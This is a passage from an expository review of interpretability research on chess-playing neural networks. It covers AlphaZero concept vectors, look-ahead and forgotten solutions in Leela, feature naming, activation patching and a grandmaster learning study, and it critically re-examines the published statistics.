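Researchers usually name a feature after looking at the positions or squares where it is most active, but several names often fit the same examples. Poupart presents a "rook threat" feature. In one position it marks a square from which Black's rook could give check, and in another it marks a knight that White's rook could capture. "Good square for a rook" would fit both. Karvonen and colleagues show a feature for a knight on e2 or e7, but suggest that it may represent an enemy knight one square in front of its own back row. A position with the player's own knight on e2 would help decide between the two descriptions, because only the first applies to it.

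The strongest examples may also be unrepresentative. A feature could respond strongly to checkmate threats and more weakly to any queen near the king. The top 16 positions would then all contain checkmate threats, even if most of the feature's activations came from positions with a queen near the king and no such threat.

In chess, researchers can test a feature's name by writing it as a rule that a program can check. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* tests 21 features this way, using up to 1,000 activations of each. A feature counts as active on a square if its activation there is above 10% of its maximum. Precision is the share of active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active.

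| What the feature should mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A square that the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| A possible exchange of queens | 74.6% | 49.5% |
| A square where the enemy queen threatens mate | 67.0% | 10.0% |
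| A square of the same colour as the king's | 100% | 8.6% |
| The start square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

A feature's precision on a rule means little unless we know how often the rule holds across all squares. Half of all squares have the same colour as the king's square, so a random feature would reach 50% precision on that rule. Squares where the enemy queen threatens mate are rare, so 67% precision on that rule is much stronger evidence than it seems.

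A rule can also be looser than the name it is meant to test. One feature is named "checkmate target" for the player's queen or rook, but its rule only requires a square from which one of these pieces could give check. The precision of 64.5% therefore doesn't confirm that the feature is related to checkmate.

Low recall usually means a feature's name is too broad. The paper attributes it to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. If four features each marked enemy knights in a different quarter of the board, each would have 100% precision for "enemy knight" but only about 25% recall. Sparse training encourages splitting because one feature for "enemy knight on f6" can replace two features for "enemy knight" and "piece on f6". A related problem, absorption, creates gaps in a general feature. If a "pinned knight" feature's direction already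 includes the information that the piece is a knight, the general knight feature can stay inactive on pinned knights.

Computing the combined recall of all the features with high precision for a rule would test whether splitting is responsible. If ten narrow features together covered nearly every mate threat, the network's concept would match the human one, and only the dictionary would have divided it. If most threats remained uncovered, the name "mate threat" would probably be wrong. The sample from Maia-3 may contain a case of splitting, since two features in the same layer are both labelled as a square that pawns of both colours control. The labels may be too coarse to show how the two features differ.

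The reported recall could also be too high. If the researchers measured it only in positions where the feature was active somewhere, they left out positions where the rule held but the feature was completely inactive.

Rule checks are still the best available solution to the naming problem, because they test a label on ordinary activations as well as the strongest ones, and anyone can repeat them. But the researchers chose these 21 features because they could interpret them, so the results don't show what share of the 491,520 features has a clear meaning. Testing a random sample would show this. Rule checks also can't distinguish a feature for a concept that nobody has named from a meaningless feature, because both would fail every rule.

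### A mate in one

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* also follows the features that lead to a particular move. The researchers call the result a reasoning pathway and construct it as follows:

1. Run the network on the position and list the active features.
2. Remove one feature's contribution, let the network finish its computation, and record the change in the move's probability. Repeat this for every feature.
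3. Keep the features with the largest effects, which means the top 200 in the example below.
4. For each pair of these features in different layers, remove the earlier one and measure the relative change in the later one.
5. Draw an arrow between them if the change is more than 10%.

To remove or alter a feature, the researchers replace the activation h with

h + αaW

where a is the feature's activation, W is its direction and α = −1 removes it. The original network does all the remaining computation, so the errors of the sparse substitutes do not build up from layer to layer.

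In the main example, White's queen on h3 can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7, with support from a bishop on d3. BT4's policy head gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. Its top move is a pawn capture of the knight on g7 (35.8%), and a queen capture on d7 gets 26.1%. This miss is unusual, because BT4 solved 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles without search.

The pathway for the checkmate contains three Lorsa features that carry information from the bishop on d3 to h7. Blocking this transfer in all three lowered the probability of the mating move from 28.75% to 23.35%, so most of the probability does not depend on it. Setting α = −2 lowered the probability to 0.7%, but this adds the opposite of the features as well as removing them, so the result is weaker evidence of how much they normally contribute.

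Another feature represents the squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. Black has a rook on f7, but the knight on g7 stands between it and the pawn on h7, so the feature is active on g7 and not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.32%. This is good evidence for their interpretation, because it is the effect we would expect if the feature represents the rook's defense.

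Their explanation of why BT4 underrates the checkmate is less convincing. Removing White's pawn on g2 from the board raised the move's probability to 91.7%, and removing only the feature for that pawn raised it to 90.6%. The pawn protects the queen on h3, and removing the pawn's feature also weakened a feature for queen exchanges, which tends to be more active when the queen is protected. The researchers conclude that the network overvalued White's defensive position and was therefore less likely to move the queen. But suppressing the queen-exchange feature directly, even with α = −2, raised the mating move's probability by only 3.62 percentage points, compared with almost 62 from removing the pawn feature.

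Much of the increase in the checkmate's probability may come from how the network evaluates the alternatives, not from how it recognises the mate. The policy head gives each move a score, called a logit, and a move's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Removing the pawn feature raised the logit of the checkmate from 2.04 to 3.53, but it also lowered the logits of the two competing captures from about 2 to −0.79 and −2.24. Either the rise or the fall alone would have brought the probability of the checkmate to about two-thirds. The pawn also shields White's king, so without it, any move that doesn't win at once may have become too dangerous.

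The researchers then compared the pathways of the network's two preferred moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either. The average was 7.05%, or about 13 shared features out of 100. The moves shared only about three features when the network strongly preferred one move, and about 24 when both moves started from the same square. The researchers interpret the low overlap as parallel reasoning about different moves.

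Part of this result follows from the design of the policy head, which scores a move by its start and destination squares. By the last layer, almost all of a move's influential features are on those two squares. Two moves with no square in common will therefore have mostly separate features, even if the network computed both in the same way. Moves from the same square share more features, which fits this explanation. A better test of whether the network processes the moves separately would compare only features from the early layers, before the information gathers on those squares.

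## Checking that the network uses a concept

A probe can read a concept from a layer even if the rest of the network doesn't use that concept. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, both equal to 1 when White's king is exposed and 0 otherwise, and the next layer uses only the second. A probe that relies on the first number will be perfectly accurate, but changing that number will never change the move. This can easily happen in real networks, because much of one layer's output is carried into the next whether or not anything uses it.

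To find out whether the network uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activation partway through, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the new output with the old one.

### Adding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues tested their vectors by concept amplification, which replaces a layer's activation z with

z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

where v is the concept vector and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original activation gives way, and β sets the length of the added vector relative to z. They chose β by cross-validation and found that 0.01 worked best overall.

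They ran the test on the Strategic Test Suite, one theme at a time:

1. Run AlphaZero's network without search and count the positions in which the policy head's top move is one the suite recommends. Call this number A.
2. Add the theme's vector at one layer and count again, which gives Ã.
3. Compute the relative change, (Ã − A)/A.

A rise from 50 solved positions to 55 would therefore count as 10%. Schut and colleagues tested amplification at layers 18, 19 and 23. It could increase the number of solved positions, and the increase was largest for the vectors that had satisfied the most constraints on held-out data. The main text shows the gains only as curves for different values of α, so their size is hard to judge.

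Besides adding a concept, the formula shrinks the original activation. At α = 0.5, it halves that activation and adds a vector only 0.5% as long as the original. This addition is still enough to matter because the concept vectors are sparse. If all of the added length fell on one of layer 19's 16,384 activations, it would be about 1.3 times the typical size of a halved activation. But the halving could also change the move, because it gives the constants in later layers more relative weight. Repeating the test with β = 0 would measure this effect separately.

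The shrinkage is the same for every vector, so it does not by itself explain why better vectors gave larger gains. But the themes with the best vectors may have had more room for improvement. The vectors may also partly represent an advantage for the side to move, which could help on any puzzle. One could check this by adding the vector for knight outposts in positions about open files. If it helped as much there as in outpost positions, it would not be specific to outposts.

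Even a clear result would show only that later layers respond to the direction when someone adds it to the activations. The network might still rarely use that direction in ordinary positions.

### Removing a concept vector

Removal asks whether the network needs the direction. The simplest version subtracts the part of z that lies along v:

z′ = z − (v · z / ‖v‖²)v

The concept score v · z′ is then zero, and the component of z perpendicular to v stays the same. For example, if z = (3, 4) and v = (1, 1), the original score v · z is 7 and z′ = (−0.5, 0.5).

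This example also shows a problem. AlphaZero's layers replace negative numbers with zero, so they could never produce −0.5, and the later layers may react to the strange input instead of the missing concept. A gentler method moves the score to its average m over ordinary positions:

z′ = z + ((m − v · z) / ‖v‖²)v

If m = 5, this gives z′ = (2, 3), which is a possible activation.

If the move changes, the researcher should check that removing random directions of similar importance doesn't change it as often. If the move stays the same, the network may still use the concept, because it may store the same information elsewhere. In the example of the exposed king, if the next layer used the larger of the two numbers, removing either one would not affect its output, but removing both would. The problem is serious for vectors fitted to a few dozen comparisons, since many other vectors would have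 satisfied the same constraints and removal tests only one.

### Copying activations between positions

Activation patching needs no concept vector. A researcher takes a position and makes a "corrupted" copy with one small difference, such as an extra pawn, then:

1. Runs the network on the corrupted position and saves its activations.
2. Runs the network on the original position, but replaces the activation of one square in one layer with the saved one.
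3. Lets the remaining layers finish and records how much the probability of the best move has changed.

The inserted numbers come from a real position, so they are more natural than those produced by adding or subtracting a vector, although the mixture of two positions may still be unusual. A large effect means that the chosen square held information that differed between the positions and affected the output. Patching replaces everything the layer stores for that square, so it does not identify which information mattered. Copying the other way, from the original position into the corrupted one, would test whether that square alone can restore the best move.

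Researchers usually measure the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the best move. A fall of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Since the probabilities of all legal moves add up to 1, part of a fall may come from a rise in another move's score.

### Look-ahead in Leela

A network looks ahead if it represents future moves and uses them to choose the current one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) tested the T82 network for this without any external search. The paper numbers moves by ply, so the solver makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In its main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black can only capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

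They wanted puzzles that simple rules of thumb could not solve. As a stand-in for such rules, they used Little Demon 2, a convolutional Leela network with only 390,000 parameters, compared with 109 million in T82. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept one only if its solution had at least three plies and:

- Little Demon 2 gave none of the solver's moves a probability above 10%;
- T82 gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%;
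- Little Demon 2 gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

The researchers also used the weak network, Little Demon 2, to build the corrupted positions. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square, and discarded the illegal ones. They kept a candidate only if it brought T82's probability for the solution below 10% and lowered the solution's log odds in Little Demon 2 by no more than 0.2. They also rejected changes that clearly improved the solver's position, since these often just created a better move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining candidates, they took the one that changed Little Demon 2's move probabilities least. In the resulting position, the solution fails for a reason that T82 detects but Little Demon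 2 doesn't.

### Patching the square of a future move

In the example puzzle, patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer, h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 had the largest effect in the late ones. The h6 and g6 results are unsurprising, because the corrupted position differs on h6 and the policy head reads the knight move partly from g6. But h4 matters only after the knight move and the capture.

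The pattern held across the dataset. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the corrupted one and the targets of the first and third moves. This averaged only 0.55.

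The information on h4 could be "my rook will move here", or it could be a fact about the current board, such as "an enemy piece defends this square". Even in the second case, the network would have to connect that fact with a knight move to a different square, so the result is hard to explain by rules that consider only the first move.

### The attention heads involved

The researchers next patched the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, from h4 to g6 in the example. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information backward in time.

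They then set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had. The effect was smaller in most puzzles, but it is remarkable that one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights can matter this much.

Other heads seem to work out what a future move would achieve. Of the 360 heads, the team found 22 whose attention patterns follow the moves of a knight, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could carry information about what a rook would attack from there. To test this, the researchers stopped the heads for the third move's piece type from carrying information out of that move's target square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact so that the network could still represent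 the move. In 60% of the puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other piece types, or using a random square, had little effect.

### Predicting the third move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the third move's target, given the first move's target t. The probe is bilinear, which means that it compares the activations of two squares. Leaving out a bias term, it gives each square y the score

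(U h_y) · (V h_t)

where h_y and h_t are the activations of the two squares and U and V are learned tables that reduce each activation from 768 numbers to 32. A softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. This copies the way an attention head such as L12H12 compares squares. A second probe of the same kind predicts where the moving piece starts.

Probe accuracy mostly rose with depth and peaked at 92% after layer 12. A probe on an untrained copy of the network reached only 15%. The abstract describes the 92% as accuracy for the whole move, but the detailed results list it as accuracy for the target square.

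The untrained network is a weak baseline here because, in forcing puzzles, someone who knows the first move can often guess where the third will land. A probe on Little Demon 2's activations would show how much of the 92% accuracy is possible with a network that can't solve the puzzles.

### What the choice of puzzles leaves open

The selection makes sense for finding look-ahead, but it provides little evidence of how often T82 uses it. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they list their focus on unusually complex positions as a limitation. They add that chess may favour look-ahead more than other tasks do.

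The filter also changed the kind of puzzle in the sample. In 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before filtering, the first and second moves have the same target square, usually because the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent captures it. On the remaining 17%, most effects were weaker, and the result for L12H12 reversed, so that removing the single weight had less effect than removing the other 4,095. The clearest evidence for information moving "backward in time" therefore comes from sacrifices, and L12H12 may do something else in other positions.

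Patching the target square of the opponent's reply has no comparable effect when that square differs from the first move's target, although one would expect a calculation of three moves to include the second. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. They tested only one line per puzzle, so the results do not show whether T82 compares several lines, as a search would.

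### Look-ahead or pattern recognition?

A strong player may find the knight sacrifice without calculating, by recognising a pattern in which sacrificing a piece opens a file for a rook. T82 could have learned such patterns, including the third move, from self-play. All three lines of evidence are compatible with this explanation, because the square h4 would be important, an attention head would connect it to g6, and a probe could predict the rook move.

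Filtering with the weak network does not rule it out either. Little Demon 2 fails on patterns too complicated for a network of its size, but T82 has about 280 times as many parameters and could recognise many of them.

The evidence counts against the network having memorised separate combinations. The probe uses the same U and V for every puzzle and every pair of squares, so T82 seems to store the connection between the first and third moves in a common form. The piece-movement heads also apply the same rule from any square. A pattern that works for different pieces all over the board, and takes account of what a piece would attack from its new square, is similar to a short calculation.

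The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues have good evidence that, in these puzzles, the network represents future moves and its choice of move depends on them. They have not shown that it works out the position after each move and evaluates the result, and they acknowledge that they cannot describe the algorithm. A useful test would be to construct short forced wins with combinations of pieces that rarely occur in Leela's training games. If T82 still solved them and the same squares and heads mattered, recognition of familiar patterns would be a less plausible explanation.

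### Solutions that disappear in later layers

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that T82 solves. In a study first posted in August 2025, Sandmann and colleagues looked at puzzles in which the correct move appears inside the network and then disappears.

The logit lens is a method for seeing which move the network would favour after a given layer. It sets the outputs of all later attention and MLP parts to zero, keeps the rescaling steps, and passes the result to the policy head. In games between the resulting policies, the one read from the input alone had an Elo rating of 351. The ratings rose to 1117 after layer 11, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network (the layers run from 0 to 14).

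A "forgotten" puzzle is one where the correct first move ranks highest after some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 such puzzles in the Lichess set and also collected 23,601 that the network solves. They write that they used the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, but the thresholds they give for the weak network are stricter, at 5% and 70% instead of 10% and 50%.

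The forgotten solutions are mostly violent moves. Of the correct first moves, 76.9% give check and 77.9% are captures, while 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network selects a quiet move instead.

Some of these solutions may have appeared by accident. The researchers' example shows that early layers tend to rank captures highly, whether or not they are good. With so many layers, one will sometimes rank the correct move first just because it is a capture. The evidence is stronger for the 3,781 puzzles in which the correct move still ranked first after the second-to-last layer.

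To check whether look-ahead had failed, the team repeated the earlier experiments on forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The patching effect was clear in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for the test. In 2,068 of these, the correct move also ranked first after the second-to-last layer. For these puzzles, the team removed attention weights and checked whether the correct move lost first place at that layer.

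| Attention weights removed | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| Third-to-first-move weight in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| Largest other weight in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| Third-to-first-move weights in L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| Largest other weight in each of the two heads | 7.5% |

Head L13H3 partly makes up for the loss of L12H12, so removing only one of them understates the importance of the information they carry. Even with both weights removed, the network still ranked the correct move first in more than half of the puzzles. It may have arrived at the move in those puzzles by some other route or without look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues therefore present the percentages as lower bounds.

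### Do safety preferences override look-ahead?

Sandmann and colleagues argue that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games but overrides the correct solution in these puzzles. To measure it, they calculated how the moves favoured by each layer would change a Stockfish 8 concept c:

Δc = Σ π(m) (c(s_m) − c(s))

Here, s is the position, s_m is the position after move m, and π(m) is the probability the layer's policy gives to m. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

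The team then steered the network against this preference. For each concept, they found the direction g in which a change to the activations would most increase Δc in the final output, averaged over ordinary positions. They replaced the activation h with

h′ = h ± αLg / ‖g‖

where L is the average length of the activations at that layer. The best setting made the network care less about the opponent's threats, with a change at layer 13 half as long as the average activation. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 more puzzles and failed on 129 it had previously solved. With the same setting, it solved 71.7% of the separate collection of 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

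Random directions worked much less well, so a large disturbance alone does not explain the improvement. Steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. These percentages imply that roughly 240 of the 519 newly solved puzzles had never been solved at any layer. Steering therefore did more than uncover solutions that the network had rejected. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, so a more aggressive network would do better on them even if it had not already found the answer.

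The experiment shows that making the network less cautious is often enough to restore the correct move. It is weaker evidence that caution removed the move in the first place. It also does not show that T82 has an internal concept of "the opponent's threats", because the researchers defined the direction by its effect on the output. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that they cannot describe how the network implements its safety preferences.

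The researchers' evidence that the final choice is a mistake is stronger. On the forgotten puzzles, the search used in training gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, and the correct move was the most visited in 99.4% of the puzzles. This matters because Leela's policy head learns to predict the search, so the quiet move could have been the right prediction if the search had chosen it too. The value head also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the network's choice in 97.0% of cases. The late layers are still useful overall, since the last one adds almost 600 Elo points, but they make the network's choice worse in some tactical positions.

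### Giving a concept as the reason for a move

Suppose a researcher wants to claim that T82 plays the knight to g6 because of the checkmate on h4. A probe that predicts the rook move shows that the information is available. The researcher also has to disturb that information in this position and check whether the knight move loses probability. Similar changes to other squares or directions should have little effect. An average over thousands of puzzles can't establish the claim for this position, since the most important weight in L12H12 had a large effect in only a minority of them.

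The claim should also specify how much the concept contributes. In one forgotten puzzle, removing that weight lowered the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead clearly supported the move, but the network still preferred another one. A network can therefore represent a mate, and the mate can raise the probability of the knight move, without the network playing the knight move because of the mate.

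A claim that the full engine uses a concept needs a further test, because the search can choose a different move from the policy head's top move. Given enough search, Leela solves forgotten puzzles that its network gets wrong. Schut and colleagues found their dynamic concepts in lines chosen by a search, but their amplification test measured only the policy head's top move. Showing that a concept is responsible for the move AlphaZero plays would require altering the concept in every position the network evaluates during the search, then checking whether the most visited move changes.

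## Explaining the concepts to people and testing whether they learn

A chess player cannot interpret a concept vector given as a list of 16,384 numbers. Researchers can make the vector easier to understand by showing positions that illustrate it, linking it to concepts that already have names, or describing it in words. Schut and colleagues tried all three, but the grandmasters in their study saw only positions and AlphaZero's lines of play. The study therefore tested whether the grandmasters could learn from examples, not whether the links or descriptions would help them.

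### Two positions with one concept

In one of the prototypes for an AlphaZero concept, mentioned earlier, White moves a bishop to g5 on move 9 to provoke Black's pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster who had missed this move explained why the bishop goes to g5 first. If it goes straight to e3, Black can exchange knights on f3, move the other knight to h5 and then push a pawn to f5. With Black's pawn on h6, the push to f5 is weaker, and White can later open lines by advancing a pawn to g5.

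The pawn on h6 also makes the queen sacrifice in this line work. After the bishop's retreat, Black castles, the players exchange knights on d4, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black's other knight then moves to g4, uncovering an attack on the queen by the bishop on g7. White leaves the queen under attack and takes the knight, ending up with a knight, a bishop and a pawn for the queen. Schut and colleagues judge that White is better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable.

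In another prototype of the concept, White's king is on b1 and White is about to make move 21. The same grandmaster wanted to push a pawn to g5, but AlphaZero moved the queen to d2. The queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects the pawn on f4 and prepares to advance the b-pawn to b4. That advance is unusual because it removes a pawn from in front of White's king. In one continuation, White gives up the b-pawn on move 26 and a knight on move 30, then moves a rook from h3 to a3 to join an attack on Black's king.

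Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical weaknesses to place one's own pieces better while restricting the opponent's pieces. This description fits both positions, but it would also fit many other good moves.

### Linking a concept to named ones

Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, compares explaining AlphaZero's concepts to translating the Dutch word "gezellig". English has no equivalent, but words like "cosiness", "fun" and "warmth" give some idea of the meaning. Schut similarly built a graph that links AlphaZero's concepts to concepts from Stockfish's evaluation and the Strategic Test Suite.

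The graph starts from the assumption that related concepts occur in the same positions. A static concept's score in a position is the dot product of its vector with the activation, as before. For a dynamic concept, Schut adds up the scores along the line of play that the search chose:

s_c(x) = Σₜ v_c · z⁺ₜ

A regression then predicts the score of an AlphaZero concept c from the scores of the named concepts k. It chooses the weights β to minimise

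Σₓ (s_c(x) − Σₖ βₖ sₖ(x))² + λ‖β‖²

(The thesis prints the penalty as part of the prediction, presumably by mistake.) If βₖ differs from zero at the 5% significance level, the graph gets an arrow from k to c. Arrows in the other direction come from a second set of regressions, which predict each named concept from AlphaZero's concepts. Schut used 2,000 positions from human games for static concepts and 2,000 from AlphaZero's games for dynamic ones. Schut kept only the named concepts whose vectors satisfied more than 90% of the held-out constraints.

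The concept behind 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 has two especially strong links:

- **Space.** The arrow from AlphaZero's concept to White's space has a positive weight, and the arrow back has a negative one. Schut's explanation is that the plan increases White's space, which is easier if White has little of it to begin with.
- **Recapture.** The arrows have positive weights in both directions. Schut suggests that the plan may involve recapturing or winning material later in the line, as it does after 9.Bg5.

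The explanation for space is plausible, but the signs could be opposite without a "before" and an "after", simply because the two regressions hold different concepts constant. The link to recapture is also not very informative, because exchanges occur in all kinds of lines.

The graph is also dense, with 180,609 of 625,681 possible arrows (29%). A 5% threshold would produce about 31,000 arrows even if none of the concepts were related. With so many pairs linked, a player learns little from the existence of a link and has to rely on the weights, which reflect how often two concepts occur together as well as how strongly they are related.

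Schut checked the graph by training student networks on the prototypes of one concept and testing them on five linked concepts and five unlinked ones. Linked concepts might be easier to learn, so she subtracted the scores of a student trained on random positions. The remaining gain was significantly larger for the linked concepts. This is some of the best evidence that different vectors carry different knowledge, because a student that had only improved at chess in general should have gained about as much on both groups. But Schut shows the result for only two concepts, and although it supports the links, it doesn't confirm what any of them mean.

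### Putting a concept into words

Schut and colleagues' method does not describe the concepts it finds in words, so they wrote their own descriptions and warned that these may be incomplete. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word.

In the forum discussion of *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a player called CheckRaiseMate could not find a common theme in the two positions or see how to use the concept to play better. CheckRaiseMate also asked whether something that nobody can put into words is a concept at all, or just a random mixture of information from AlphaZero's weights. Someone replied that the concept was too broad for a simple name. The blog's writer, jk_182, suggested that it may be a combination of several ideas and that people would need more examples to identify it. Another contributor pointed out that strong players often find a move by intuition and cannot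 explain it.

The last point is a fair defence of concepts without names, since a player can recognise a promising sacrifice long before they can define one. But someone who has grasped an unnamed concept should still be able to pick out new examples of it. CheckRaiseMate's difficulty with two positions suggests a simple way to test this. Researchers could show players several prototypes, then ask which of two new positions belongs with them, using pairs with similar material and equally surprising moves. They could repeat the test with players who have only read the description. If those players did no better than chance, the description would be too vague to identify the concept.

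Other researchers have started from language that people already use. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) collected 10,000 games of Go with human comments. They trained linear probes to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position would mention a term such as "atari", a threat to capture stones on the next move. The probes could predict such terms from two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and one trained by reinforcement learning, most easily from the later layers. The labels reflect what a commentator thought worth mentioning, so a position may contain an atari even if the comment doesn't mention it.

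In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024) used concept vectors from a chess engine to select the ideas most relevant to a move, then gave these to a language model to write a comment on the move. Human judges found the comments accurate, informative and fluent, but a good comment may leave out the engine's actual reason for the move. Both methods also need a list of terms or concepts in advance, so they could describe familiar parts of the plan behind 21.Qd2 but could not name what that move has in common with 9.Bg5.

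### The grandmaster study

Schut and colleagues worked with Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. One of them had a rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three were between 2700 and 2800. The study had three phases:

1. Each grandmaster solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, without knowing which puzzles belonged together.
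2. The grandmaster studied AlphaZero's lines for the same puzzles.
3. The grandmaster solved four new puzzles for each concept.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last phase and counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. They report that each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles. This total appears to count the first-phase puzzles twice, which would leave 24 to 32 different puzzles.

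The preprint gives the scores as percentages, while the journal article gives the number of puzzles solved. Neither gives totals, but they are easy to calculate.

| Grandmaster | Concepts | Solved before | Solved after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |
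| Calculated total | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | 11 |

The journal article prints the last grandmaster's final score as 7 of 15. This is probably a misprint, because four puzzles for each of four concepts make 16, and only 7 of 16 matches the reported gain of six percentage points.

The grandmaster who missed both 9.Bg5 and 21.Qd2 solved none of the four puzzles for that concept at first, but two of four after studying AlphaZero's lines. In one, White's bishop moves to b3 to force a black rook into a passive position before White starts playing on the other side of the board. In the other, Black's bishop moves to c6 to discourage White from advancing the f-pawn. Both moves fit the concept's description. However, the improvement could be chance, since a player with a constant 25% chance of solving each puzzle would solve at least two of four about a quarter of the time. The case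 is also not typical, because Schut presents this concept as an example of successful learning.

She also describes a failure with a concept about playing for space and active pieces while behind in material. The grandmaster initially found AlphaZero's move, a pawn advance to g4, but missed the quiet queen move to g2 that was part of the plan. In the last phase, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance to a4 but rejected it because Black could move a rook to c5 and try to keep the extra material. AlphaZero continues by advancing the pawn to a6 and treats the rook on c5 as misplaced. This is close to a suspicion raised in the blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, that a player can know the idea and still reject the move after misjudging a variation.

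### How much can four players show?

The answer depends on what we treat as independent, so the table gives three calculations from the published scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the teaching had no effect.

| Treated as independent | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 104 answers | Gain of 21 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 39) | 0.04 |
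| 13 concepts | 8 improved, 3 unchanged, 2 worse | 0.11 |
| 4 grandmasters | Average gain of 22 points (95% interval −1 to 46) | 0.06 |

The first calculation is too optimistic, because answers by the same player on the same concept are probably related. The second leaves out the size of the changes, and the third uses only four data points. Together, they suggest that the scores probably rose, but the increase could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 40 points.

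Schut and colleagues calculate an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which is too small to be possible with the changes they describe. If eight concepts improved, two got worse and the total gain was 11 puzzles, the eight improvements must add up to at least 13. Even if they were spread as evenly as possible, the standard error would be 0.32. The average gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the reported figures, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the scores for individual concepts.

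Nearly half of the total gain comes from the grandmaster who started with no correct answers. The other three together went from 13 correct answers out of 40 to 19 out of 40, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in four. The score of zero was also probably partly bad luck, so we would expect that grandmaster to do better on a second set of puzzles even without teaching.

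### What else could explain the gain?

The first and last phases used different puzzles, so the later ones may have been easier. Because puzzles were assigned at random, easy ones were equally likely to land in either phase, which makes this a source of noise more than bias. The noise is considerable with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, but the first calculation in the table already accounts for it.

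Counting only AlphaZero's move as correct could make the scores understate or overstate what the players learned. Another move may be just as good, as in the drawn endgame with many viable moves. Schut also reports that in the last phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, and she suspects they fell back on familiar strategies. In such cases, the scores would be too low. They would be too high when a player found the right first move without understanding the plan, as happened with the pawn advance to g4.

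The study's most serious problem is that it had no control group and did not test the grandmasters on concepts they had not studied. Their scores might have risen because they got used to the format, or because the solutions showed them what kind of move AlphaZero tends to play. The researchers had chosen puzzles on which two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed, so a grandmaster who saw the solutions might reasonably have concluded that the obvious move was usually wrong.

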